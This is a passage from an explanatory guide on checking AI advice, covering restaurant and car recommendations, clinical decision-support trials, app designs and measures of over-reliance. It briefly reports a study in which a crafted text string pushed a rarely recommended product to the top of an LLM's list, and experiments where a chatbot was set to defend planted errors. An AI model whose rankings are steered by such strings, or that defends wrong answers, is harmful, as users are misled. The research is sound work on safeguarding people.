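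That is a large improvement, but the experiment made it easy. The researchers had secretly given the model the right measurements for everything except the first question about the hard pair, so anyone who asked again would probably get the right answer. Even then, more than four in ten people chose the wrong car. In ordinary use, asking again may produce the same mistake. A model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the green highlighting would then make the error more convincing.

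A shopper can check a comparison more easily if she asks for the facts behind it. Instead of asking which car has more cargo space for its length, she can ask for each car's length and its cargo space with the seats folded, then check the four numbers on the manufacturers' websites. A surprisingly small figure for a large car is a good one to check first. The LLM saved people less than two minutes per choice, which is useful when buying a phone charger but trivial compared with the cost of buying the wrong car.

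### Suggestions that businesses try to influence

An AI can get every fact right and still suggest the business that worked hardest to be found. Businesses have a strong reason to seek these recommendations. Spatharioti and colleagues cite search advertising revenue of $84 billion in 2022, and as people move from search engines to chatbots, businesses will shift some of their effort there too. Among people who had shown no interest in a brand, an AI's recommendation raised the share who then searched for it by 4.3 percentage points, according to a study by Iannelli and Ai that Pitenin cites.

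Some ways to influence AI recommendations resemble ordinary marketing. In a 2024 paper, Aggarwal and colleagues found that adding statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing to a web page could make it up to 40% more visible in AI answers. A later review by Martinez found that this holds only if the AI has already retrieved the page. Other methods are closer to cheating. Also in 2024, Kumar and Lakkaraju pushed a product that an LLM rarely recommended to the top of its list by adding a specially designed string of text. Their experiment shows that such manipulation is possible, but not how often businesses do it or whether it works on current systems.

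Businesses can also shape the answers by writing about themselves. The website that the AI systems in Bali cited most often belonged to a beach club and accounted for 5.3% of all citations, compared with 2.3% for TripAdvisor. This isn't improper, and a club's own website is the best place to find its opening hours, but it is a poor source on whether the club is any good.

The checks for restaurants and cars won't reveal this kind of influence, because the restaurant exists and the measurements are right. A diner can open the sources behind a suggestion and check who wrote them and what the writers sell. If the praise comes only from the venue or someone it pays, she should treat it as an advertisement and look for a reviewer with nothing to gain.

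Readers of the research should ask the same question. The Bali audit comes from Norly, which sells hospitality businesses tools to make them more visible to AI and profits if restaurant owners worry about being invisible. Pitenin published his plan before collecting the main data and reported results that were awkward for the industry, which makes the audit more credible than most research by vendors. He mentions other vendors' claims that between 75% and 83% of restaurants never appear in AI answers, but each claim covers a single system and none starts from a complete list of restaurants. The academic study of American cities supports the general point, since the models' suggestions left out 94.2% of the venues in the average neighbourhood.

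The evidence on what happens to consumers is weaker. The two restaurant studies used invented customers, so they can't show whether real customers followed the advice or enjoyed the meal. The people who chose between cars never had to buy or drive one and earned no bonus for being right.

### Taste, and what gets lost when everyone asks the same AI

Even after a thorough check, a diner can't be sure she will like a restaurant. An AI that knows little about her tastes may guess them from the kind of person she seems to be. Chen and colleagues had models choose from the same list of real venues for different customers. Typical spending at the places suggested to the highest-income customers was more than twice that at the places suggested to the lowest-income customers. Tourists got more expensive suggestions than local residents with the same income.

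Some of that price difference could be helpful, because richer people can afford to spend more. But when the researchers gave every customer the same generous budget, the richest still got suggestions for restaurants that cost about $13 more per visit than those suggested to the poorest. A diner will probably get better suggestions by describing meals she has enjoyed than by describing herself, though the study didn't test this.

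She should also be careful not to take a recommendation as a sign of quality. In the American study, the number of online reviews predicted whether a model would choose a restaurant much better than the average rating did. A restaurant with many reviews is more likely to come up, even if the reviewers didn't especially like it.

Two friends who separately ask an AI where to eat may well get different suggestions, but both lists will probably come from the same small part of the market. In Bali, asking a system the same question twice often produced a noticeably different list, and rewording the question usually changed it more. The most popular café received only 1.9% of all recommendations, which doesn't suggest that everyone will end up at the same few restaurants.

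Switching to another AI is of limited help. All five models in the American study left out the same 18.8% of the real venues they could choose from. If their omissions had been independent, the overlap would have been about 2%. Restaurants that AI leaves out may attract fewer customers and reviews, which would make them even less likely to be suggested in future.

AI restaurant suggestions won't necessarily favour big chains. Chen and colleagues simulated what would happen if they replaced 10% of people's restaurant choices. The average independent restaurant would gain about $14,000 a year, while the average McDonald's would lose about $42,000. The simulation assumes that people on their way to McDonald's are as likely as anyone else to ask a chatbot where to eat, which seems doubtful.

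If the diner enjoys the Thai restaurant, it hardly matters that evening that she might have liked the place next door more. But these losses add up over years of dinners, most of all for the owner next door. Rewording the question will show her a few more places, but to find the ones that no model recommends, she will need a map, a friend who knows the area, or a walk down the street.

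## Arranging the check so that it catches errors

A doctor or a cook can know how to check an AI's advice and still skip the check on a busy day. Hospitals and app companies can make this less likely by choosing when people see the AI's answer, what appears beside it and which cases get a second look. Researchers have tested many of these choices, and several raised accuracy. But in some experiments the AI was right more often than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more would have looked like an improvement, even if they caught fewer of its errors.

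### Who answers first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared consulting an AI before and after making a diagnosis. They gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise. In both groups, the AI could also show where it and the doctor disagreed and criticise each diagnosis.

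Doctors scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when they went first. The doctors who went first had scored 75% before they consulted the AI, which averaged 87% alone. The confidence interval for the difference between the two orders runs from about 2 points in favour of the doctor going first to 8 points in favour of the AI going first. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

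The order did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer that most directly affect a patient. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on these parts (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This result fits poorly with the common advice to form your own view first. Perhaps doctors who had already committed to an answer were reluctant to give it up, which lowered their scores because the AI was usually better.

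The AI may also have given worse advice when it went second, because it had seen the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues looked at 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor answered first, but in only 3% when the AI answered first. The AI anchored on the doctor's answers even though its instructions told it to disregard them. Advice that repeats a doctor's own ideas adds little, and the doctor may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

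The researchers thought of this comparison only after the trial, and 3% of 29 is a single case. Still, it is simple to have the software send the AI only the patient's details and hold back the doctor's diagnosis until the AI has replied.

Seeing the AI's answer also made some doctors do worse. In the group that answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%), nearly always by one point out of four when they fell. The overall effect was good, but a hospital would want to know how serious those 12 changes would have been for real patients.

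The trial can't show which order is better for catching errors, because that would take many cases in which the AI is wrong. In the skin disease study, the order had no detectable effect on final accuracy. A clinic whose AI clearly outperforms its doctors could therefore reasonably let the AI go first. If the doctor's main job is to catch the AI's mistakes, her own first answer is worth having even if it has some drawbacks, because without it nobody can tell whether she disagreed with the AI or never thought about the question. Doctors who answered first took only about a minute longer per case, a difference that could have been due to chance.

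### A traffic light for doubtful advice

After their trial with planted errors, Qazi and colleagues tested a way to direct doctors' attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. They gave 72 doctors who had trained in using AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three of them. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

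Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 determined the light's color. According to the trial's registry entry, each model rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%.

Doctors with the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is more encouraging than most such results, because half the recommendations were wrong, so simply agreeing more often wouldn't have been a good strategy. But the doctors got the accuracy figure and the light together, so we can't tell which helped. The score also combines sound and flawed recommendations, so it doesn't measure how many more errors the doctors caught.

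Averaging the models' ratings can hide a useful warning. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If two models give a recommendation 100% confidence and the third gives it 75%, the average is about 92% and the light is orange, the same as if all three had given it 92%. A light based on the lowest rating would turn red, but it would also turn red more often for sound advice.

A more serious problem is that the three models may share the mistake. The researchers wrote the errors in this trial, and a model can probably recognise a mistake someone else inserted more easily than one it would make itself. One of the three raters was also the model that gave the advice. In ordinary use, all three could give high ratings to an error that comes from a gap in their shared training.

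The light can then do harm by making doctors relax. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and a doctor with no light would catch 40 of them. With the light, she catches 80% of the errors marked red but only 10% of the others. If the light marks 90 of the errors red, she catches 73. If the models share most of the AI's mistakes and the light marks only 30, she catches 31, fewer than she would have caught without it. On these invented figures, the light has to mark at least 43 of the 100 errors for her to catch more with it than without it.

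A hospital can reduce this risk by including at least one check that doesn't depend on a language model, such as a fixed rule that compares a proposed dose with the patient's kidney function. The hospital should also test the light on mistakes that the AI has made on its own.

### Reminding people that they are responsible

A cheaper option for a hospital is to remind its doctors that the decision is theirs. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested several versions of this reminder with 96 physicians on a Chinese online platform. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases and then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their own.

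The researchers gave one group no statement about responsibility. They told a second group that physicians were fully responsible and a third that responsibility was shared equally. The fourth group got reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Final diagnoses that were right |
|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
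| Reminders at disagreements | 71.7% |

Reminders given when there was a disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or slightly more than one extra correct diagnosis per physician. The statement of full responsibility made no detectable difference, and neither had imposing accountability on pilots in the earlier flight research. The apparent harm from the statement of equal responsibility could be due to chance.

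These results need repeating before a hospital relies on them, because each group had only 24 physicians. Liu and Wu filed their plan before collecting any data, which makes it less worrying that they entered the trial in a clinical trial registry only after running it. The comparison also isolates the effect of timing less well than the table suggests. The other responsibility groups saw prompts during each case too, so the benefit may have come from the wording of the reminders instead.

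Physicians who got reminders at disagreements agreed with the AI more than the control group did and changed their answers more often. Those who were told that responsibility was equal did so to a similar extent, but were 22 points less accurate than the physicians who got reminders. Perhaps the reminders helped physicians change their minds at the right moments, as a good check should. With groups this small, a few unusual physicians could also account for part of the gap.

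Even if the reminders work, they can't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, because no disagreement triggers them.

### Making people think before they accept

Reminders are easy to ignore, so some designers make people think before they can accept the advice. This is usually called cognitive forcing. Doctors and pilots used versions of it long before AI, such as checklists or a rule that a doctor must name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. With AI, the software might hide the recommendation until people have given their own answer, or require a reason before they can accept it.

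Buçinca and colleagues tested such methods in 2021 on decisions about nutrition. The methods reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), but the versions that reduced it most also tended to be the most frustrating. Outside the laboratory, people can look for ways round an irritating step. A doctor who has to type a reason 40 times a day for accepting the AI's advice will probably end up pasting the same sentence each time.

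The methods don't always work even when people go along with them. *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give LLMs in decisions, cites research in which cognitive forcing may have made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. People who complete the required step may feel that they have done their checking. The paper also cites a suggestion to add friction selectively, which would at least save people's patience for the cases that need it.

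Reducing over-reliance is also not enough to show that a method works. A form so tedious that nobody ever accepted the AI's advice would eliminate both over-reliance and any benefit from the AI.

### Explanations and sources

In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Blanchard and colleagues add that explanations also reduced follow-up questions, apparently because people felt they had already been told what an answer was based on. Explanations are a popular alternative because they seem to help people judge advice without slowing them down.

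Sources, by contrast, reduced reliance on wrong answers, although people seldom opened the links. Warren and colleagues suspect the sources helped partly because they looked credible. Kim's team had also made sure the sources contained correct information. Real chatbots often link to pages that don't support the answer, so the benefit may be smaller in practice.

People read the evidence if it is easy to reach. When Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the AI's verdict, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened none. Written explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Of the participants who got no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57% of those who got one.

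Participants followed the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, so they could partly tell good advice from bad. The type of explanation made no detectable difference. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show whether the documents helped. Being asked to decide whether to use the AI's verdict was also a strong hint to check it.

In an early version of the experiment, people instead judged whether each claim was true. Some concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the task. That made sense for a study of AI advice, but a hospital might want its staff to concentrate on the documents. On this evidence, a designer should show the relevant passage next to the answer and keep the longer explanation behind a button.

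### Stated uncertainty and withheld advice

General warnings do little. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. Showing how certain the AI is of each answer has more effect, but people may follow that figure even when they shouldn't. Warren's participants used 63% of the verdicts the AI gave with high certainty and 47% of those it gave with low certainty. The researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels, which meant the figure didn't indicate whether a verdict was right.

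A confidence figure is therefore useful only if it is well calibrated for the kind of case being checked. A hospital can test this by collecting the cases in which its model gave 90% confidence and checking whether about 90% of the answers were right. A description of where the model fails may be easier to use than a number. In another study in the review, such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. For the swollen calf, the description might be "Often wrong for patients with a recent sports injury."

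The AI could also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. People then don't have to catch the error, but they may treat the advice they still get differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. About half the people got AI advice on every decision, and the rest got it on all but two in the middle. The researchers then compared how often the two groups accepted the advice on the last two decisions.

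Among people who rated their financial skills highly, 53.3% accepted the AI's advice if it had sometimes stayed silent, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. The researchers found signs that the silences spared these people some of the effort of weighing the AI's view against their own. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower after the silences (68.1% versus 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance.

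The advice in this experiment was always good, so higher acceptance did no harm, but the results don't show that people became any better at spotting bad advice. The AI withheld its advice at random, although participants had been led to believe that it advised when its input would help. If a real system is presented the same way but withholds advice at the wrong times, experts may trust the advice it does give more than they should.

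Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and withholds advice in the 150 cases where it is least certain. If 60 of the errors are in those 150 cases, its error rate in the other 850 falls from 10% to under 5%. But the AI makes the remaining 40 errors with confidence, and people may now be less alert to them. People also have to handle the 150 withheld cases alone. Withholding advice makes sense only if they do better on those cases alone than with advice that is wrong 40% of the time.

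### More agreement without better judgement

A good display should make people accept right advice more often and wrong advice less often, but many displays make people accept both more often. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, which was correct for 75% of the listings in the pool. Some people saw only its overall verdict. Those shown the most also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the car's specifications, with an explanation for each.

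| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Right advice that people accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice that people rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |

The first row, which the researchers call appropriate reliance, rose by five points. But it counts every right decision, including those of people who accepted good advice without knowing it was good. The other rows show that people with the fuller display accepted more advice, both right and wrong, which raised the total because three-quarters of the advice was right. They were still right less often than someone who accepted every verdict unread, who would have been right about 75% of the time.

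For every 1,000 decisions, the fuller display led people to accept about 72 more pieces of correct advice but catch about 20 fewer errors. The simple display is therefore better if accepting wrong advice does more than about three and a half times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. That is unlikely in a decision about a used car but quite possible in one about a blood clot.

Much of the damage came when the two separate verdicts agreed. On those listings, people rejected 37.5% of the wrong advice without seeing the verdicts but only 25% when shown them, although the AI was no more accurate there. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues point out that both verdicts came from the same model and could share the same errors, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. These figures rest on only eight listings where the verdicts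 matched and the AI was wrong, but they are a reason to be cautious about green lights and messages that several models agree.

The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict. That should avoid the false reassurance, but people would still need to know what to do about a conflict. A designer would have to find out how often conflicts turn out to involve an error and show that figure next to the warning.

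Some of the gains in the other trials may have the same explanation. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, an organisation can raise average accuracy just by making the AI's advice more persuasive. That may be worth doing, but the organisation shouldn't count it as a check on the AI.

### A design for a clinic

Suppose a clinic uses an AI model to help diagnose swollen legs. Nobody has tested the design below as a whole, and some of its parts are each supported by only one small trial.

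1. The doctor records the findings, her diagnosis and her estimate of the chance of a clot. The software sends the model only the findings, and shows its answer once she has saved hers. This keeps each from anchoring on the other's first answer.
2. Beside the model's answer, she sees the findings it used, the relevant guideline passage and a line about the patients on whom it tends to be wrong. She can open a longer explanation if she wants one.
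3. If the two diagnoses match, the software shows no green tick or message of agreement.
4. If they differ, a short prompt reminds her that the decision is hers. It asks which findings each diagnosis leaves unexplained and which test would settle the question.
5. Some combinations of findings lead to a scan even if the doctor and the model agree that there is no clot. The clinic's doctors write this rule in advance.
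6. The model gives no advice on kinds of patients for whom the clinic hasn't tested it, such as pregnant women. The screen gives the reason and makes clear that no advice doesn't mean no clot.

In the earlier example with partly shared errors, the doctor and the model disagreed about 180 of 1,000 patients and were both wrong about 60. A three-minute prompt would take nine hours in total if used only for disagreements and 50 hours if used for everyone. Using it only for disagreements can't catch any of the 60 shared errors, so the clinic also needs the scanning rule. If that rule applied to 200 of the patients on whom they agreed, and these included half of the shared errors, the scans would find up to 30 mistakes. About seven scans per mistake seems reasonable when the mistake might be a missed clot.

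The most doubtful choice here is to have the doctor answer first, since doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues made better final decisions when the AI answered first. In that trial, however, the AI saw the answers of the doctors who went first, which this design prevents. If the clinic's records show that the model is right in nearly every disagreement on a question, having the doctor answer first takes time and adds little, and the clinic should let the model answer first or make the final decision on that question.

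### A design for a recipe app

The designers of a recipe app can't expect people to write their own recipe before they see the AI's. Cooks will also put up with very few interruptions, so the app should interrupt them only for mistakes that could hurt somebody.

The app first asks whether anyone eating the meal has an allergy. If the cook mentions a guest who can't eat nuts, an ordinary program compares every ingredient with a list that food specialists maintain. The app uses this program instead of a second LLM because a second LLM might make the same mistake as the first. If an ingredient definitely contains nuts, the app replaces it and runs the new recipe through the same program before the cook sees it.

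Pesto is harder, because the app has no record of which jar the cook has. It puts a note on that line: "Some brands contain nuts. Read the label on your jar." She has to tick a box beside the note before the cooking instructions open. She could tick it without looking, but the box appears only once or twice in a recipe, and only when she has told the app about an allergy.

In a set of 1,000 recipes with ten ingredients each, a warning on every ingredient would produce 10,000 notes, and cooks would soon stop reading them. If 30 of the recipes are for guests with a nut allergy, and each of those has two doubtful ingredients, flagging only those ingredients would produce 60 notes.

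The app never labels a finished recipe "nut-free", because that would encourage the cook to skip checking the jar's ingredients, which the app can't verify. For chicken, the cooking step includes a food safety agency's safe internal temperature, so she sees it without opening a link. The app doesn't interrupt her about salt, because she can taste the sauce.

If she asks how to preserve garlic in oil, the app withholds the AI's answer, explains that a mistake could cause botulism, and offers a recipe that a food safety agency has tested. If the app only refused, she might ask another chatbot.

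The list of ingredients is the weak point in this design. If it omits a regional spice paste made with peanuts, every cook who uses that paste misses the same warning. The app should therefore treat any ingredient it doesn't recognise as doubtful, even though some cooks will then read the label on a harmless jar of mustard.

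## Measuring whether the check works

A clinic that has set up a check still has to find out whether the check catches errors. The software can count how often doctors accept or override the AI's recommendations, but these counts don't show whether the recommendations they override are the incorrect ones.

### Two reviewers who agree with the AI equally often

In an invented example, an AI judges whether each of 200 patients has a clot and is right about 180 of them. Two reviewers, A and B, separately check all 200 recommendations.

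| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 180 | 178 | 168 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Agreement with the AI | 93% | 93% |
| Override rate | 7% | 7% |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 90% |
| Under-reliance rate | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| Right final decisions | 95% | 85% |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer accepts (8 out of 20 for A). The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that a reviewer rejects (2 out of 180 for A). Rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer here because a patient either has a clot or doesn't. With several possible diagnoses, a reviewer could reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another.

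The AI alone is right about 90% of the patients. A raises that to 95% and B lowers it to 85%, although they agree with the AI equally often. Their agreement rate looks reasonable, because a perfect reviewer would agree with this AI 90% of the time. B's 14 overrides caught two of the AI's errors, which is hardly better than chance, since 14 random overrides would catch one or two.

Final accuracy is more useful than agreement, but it can also hide problems. Suppose 20 of 200 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who accepts all of them gets 90% right, and so does one who catches ten of the errors but rejects ten correct recommendations. A clinic needs both the over-reliance rate and the under-reliance rate to tell the two apart.

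Asking reviewers how much they rely on the AI is a poor substitute for counting how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

### Whether the advice changed the answer

When A accepts a wrong recommendation, she may have given up a right answer of her own, or she may have been wrong all along. To separate these cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that need the person's answer from before the advice:

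- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose A and B each started with the right answer for 150 of the 180 patients the AI got right and for 14 of the 20 it got wrong, and neither changed an answer the AI agreed with. When the AI was right and they had started with a wrong answer, A switched to the right one in 28 of 30 cases (93%) and B in 18 (60%). When the AI was wrong and they had started with the right answer, A kept it in 12 of 14 cases (86%) and B in 2 (14%).

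These measures count only initial disagreements, so they leave out the six patients whom both the reviewer and the AI misdiagnosed at first. The over-reliance rate includes them. A clinic should track both kinds of measure, since those six patients also got the wrong diagnosis.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people trying to spot fake hotel reviews. Half the advice was wrong. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance fell only slightly, from 71.9% to 69.5%. The researchers concluded that people hadn't simply become more compliant. That may be right, but the result is also compatible with a fall of about ten points in self-reliance, which would have cancelled out the benefit. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples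 led people to adopt more correct advice but also to give up more of their own correct answers.

A clinic that normally shows the AI's answer first could still calculate these measures by asking for the doctor's own view first on a random sample of patients.

### Deferring too often, or to the wrong advice

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people defer to the AI from how well they choose when to defer. It defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer.

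A and B each disagreed with the AI about 44 patients at first, and each followed it in 30 of those cases, or 68%. The AI was right in 30 of the 44, so both deferred as often as a perfect judge would have. But A chose correctly in 40 of the cases and B in only 20.

To measure this, Guo and colleagues compare people's results with two scores. The first is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher, which is 90% here. The second is the score of an ideal judge who makes the best possible choice in every disagreement. That score is 97% here, because the person and the AI are both wrong about the remaining six patients. Working together could therefore add at most seven points.

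An ideal judge who had to defer as often as the reviewer does might score less than 97%. Guo and colleagues call that shortfall reliance loss. Any further shortfall in the reviewer's score is discrimination loss, which comes from deferring on the wrong cases. The table adds reviewer C, who had the same first answers but always follows the AI.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the reviewer follows the AI | 68% | 68% | 100% |
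| Right final decisions | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Reliance loss | 0 points | 0 points | 7 points |
| Discrimination loss | 2 points | 12 points | 0 points |

(Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the seven-point gap, which makes B's discrimination loss 171%.)

C would benefit from keeping her own judgement more often when the AI disagrees, provided she can do it for the patients the AI gets wrong. B already does this often enough but needs help recognising which patients those are. If training doesn't help B do that, the clinic would get better results by having B accept every AI recommendation.

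The ordinary definitions lead to conflicting advice about B. He does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that he should defer to it more, but 18 of his 30 mistakes came from accepting its wrong recommendations, which suggests that he should defer less.

Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment with law school admission questions. People deferred to the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much.

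The ideal score of 97% assumes that something in each patient's record would reveal who was right, which is optimistic. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower figure by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. A clinic with only a few dozen disagreements would struggle to do this well, and could start with the two simple error rates.

### What researchers measure

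Researchers haven't settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis counted what their 22 experiments reported:

| Measure | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement with the AI | 8 |
| Switching to the AI's answer | 8 |

Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results and excluded, among others, studies that measured reliance only by accuracy, agreement or switching, so the 22 that remained are some of the more careful ones. Even so, 20 of them tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Most of the measures also treat advice as either entirely right or entirely wrong. A chatbot's recipe can list safe ingredients but give a dangerous cooking time, so someone would have to score each part separately.

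### Planting errors to find out who catches them

All these measures depend on knowing which recommendations were wrong. If an AI errs in 2% of cases, 1,000 recommendations contain about 20 errors, and to find them someone has to establish the right answer for all 1,000. Investigating only the overrides takes less work but misses every error that the reviewer accepted. An auditor can avoid this problem by planting errors, since she knows where they are.

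Researchers often plant far more errors than a usable product would make. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) gave radiologists wrong results for 12 of 90 chest X-rays. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false AI finding.

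High rates like these can make reviewers look better than they are, because people miss a larger share of the things they seldom see. In breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed a much smaller share of the cancers than radiologists had during ordinary work. A reviewer who almost never sees the AI fail probably has the same difficulty, though the study tested rare cancers rather than rare AI errors.

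A clinic can follow the example of Evans and colleagues and hide its tests in ordinary work. To do this without harming patients:

1. Use old cases with known outcomes, under test identities, so that no current patient's treatment depends on the answer.
2. Take the wrong advice from the AI's own past mistakes where possible. Invented errors may be easier to spot.
3. Include old cases with sound advice, to measure under-reliance and to keep reviewers from treating every test case as a trap.
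4. Make sure that test results can't reach a real patient's record or trigger a prescription. Somebody outside the review team should keep the list and be able to stop the test.
5. Tell staff beforehand that tests will happen, but not when, and give them the result soon after each one.

A recipe app should never test whether people catch errors by adding hazelnuts to a recipe that somebody is about to cook for an allergic guest. Even if the app is set to reveal the test a minute later, the cook may have closed it by then. Volunteers can instead review test recipes that nobody will cook.

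Planted errors can also change what reviewers do. Many airports project images of bombs and other threats onto X-rays of real luggage, then tell officers whether they caught the fake. This gives officers practice and feedback that they can't get from real bombs, which are too rare. But some of the images look artificial, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could make the tests less effective. A doctor might similarly learn to recognise the wording of planted advice without getting better at catching real mistakes. She might also become so suspicious that she rejects more correct advice, so a clinic should watch the under-reliance rate on real cases after the tests begin.

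### How many errors are enough

If reviewers catch seven of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 35% to 93%, so they might miss most errors or very few. If they catch 70 of 100, the interval is about 60% to 79%. Even catching all ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.

Small samples can still reveal large differences. A caught 12 of 20 errors (interval 36% to 81%) and B caught 2 of 20 (1% to 32%), so the clinic can be fairly sure that A is better at catching errors. A gradual decline is much harder to notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%, a clinic would need about 350 planted errors before the fall and 350 after it.

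Planting 100 errors at a realistic rate can take months. Suppose a clinic sees 50 patients a day and its AI errs in 2% of cases. Planting one error for every 100 real patients raises the error rate reviewers encounter to about 3%, which is still realistic, but reaching 100 planted errors takes 200 working days. Planting them ten times as often would take only 20 days, but it would raise the rate to about 11%, which would probably make reviewers more alert than usual.

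Showing the same ten errors to ten reviewers produces 100 answers, but if a few of the errors happen to be obvious, everyone catches them and the clinic overestimates how well its reviewers would do on other errors. Pooling the answers can also hide one reviewer like B among several like A. It is sensible to plant a few errors in daily work to see whether people are paying attention, and to compare reviewers in separate sessions with a larger and more varied set.

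### Signs of over-reliance in chat logs

The way people work with a chatbot may give some warning of over-reliance before anyone has checked the result. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to do three tasks with a chatbot that gave planted misinformation: rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. A browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. For the article and the trip, the researchers measured over-reliance by how many of the planted errors appeared in people's answers. For the ranking, they compared people's scores with and without the chatbot.

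They then cut the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. It found 154 groups, of which 54 were consistent enough to keep. Eighteen of those had clearly high or low over-reliance.

On the trip task, people who over-relied typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. The others did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully at the start. On the ranking task, people who over-relied kept returning to the chatbot's answer, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds, while the others read it and then finished the ranking on their own.

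Some people also hesitated and questioned the chatbot, then accepted its wrong answer. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors, so asking it to justify its answers didn't help people catch them.

These signs are better for choosing which sessions to audit than for judging anyone. The study gave each window the person's score for the whole task, so it can't show that an error got through in that minute. Everyone in the study also used a chatbot with planted errors, and someone who sensibly copies from a reliable chatbot might produce the same log. Recording every keystroke is also intrusive, and an employer could learn more about the quality of the work by checking a sample of it.

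### Warning signs in daily use

Some signs of a failing check are easier to collect. Each can have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to investigate.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide within seconds. | The cases are easy. | Time some careful reviews for comparison, and see whether reviewers open the evidence. If they are rushing, give them fewer cases. A compulsory delay may only make them wait. |
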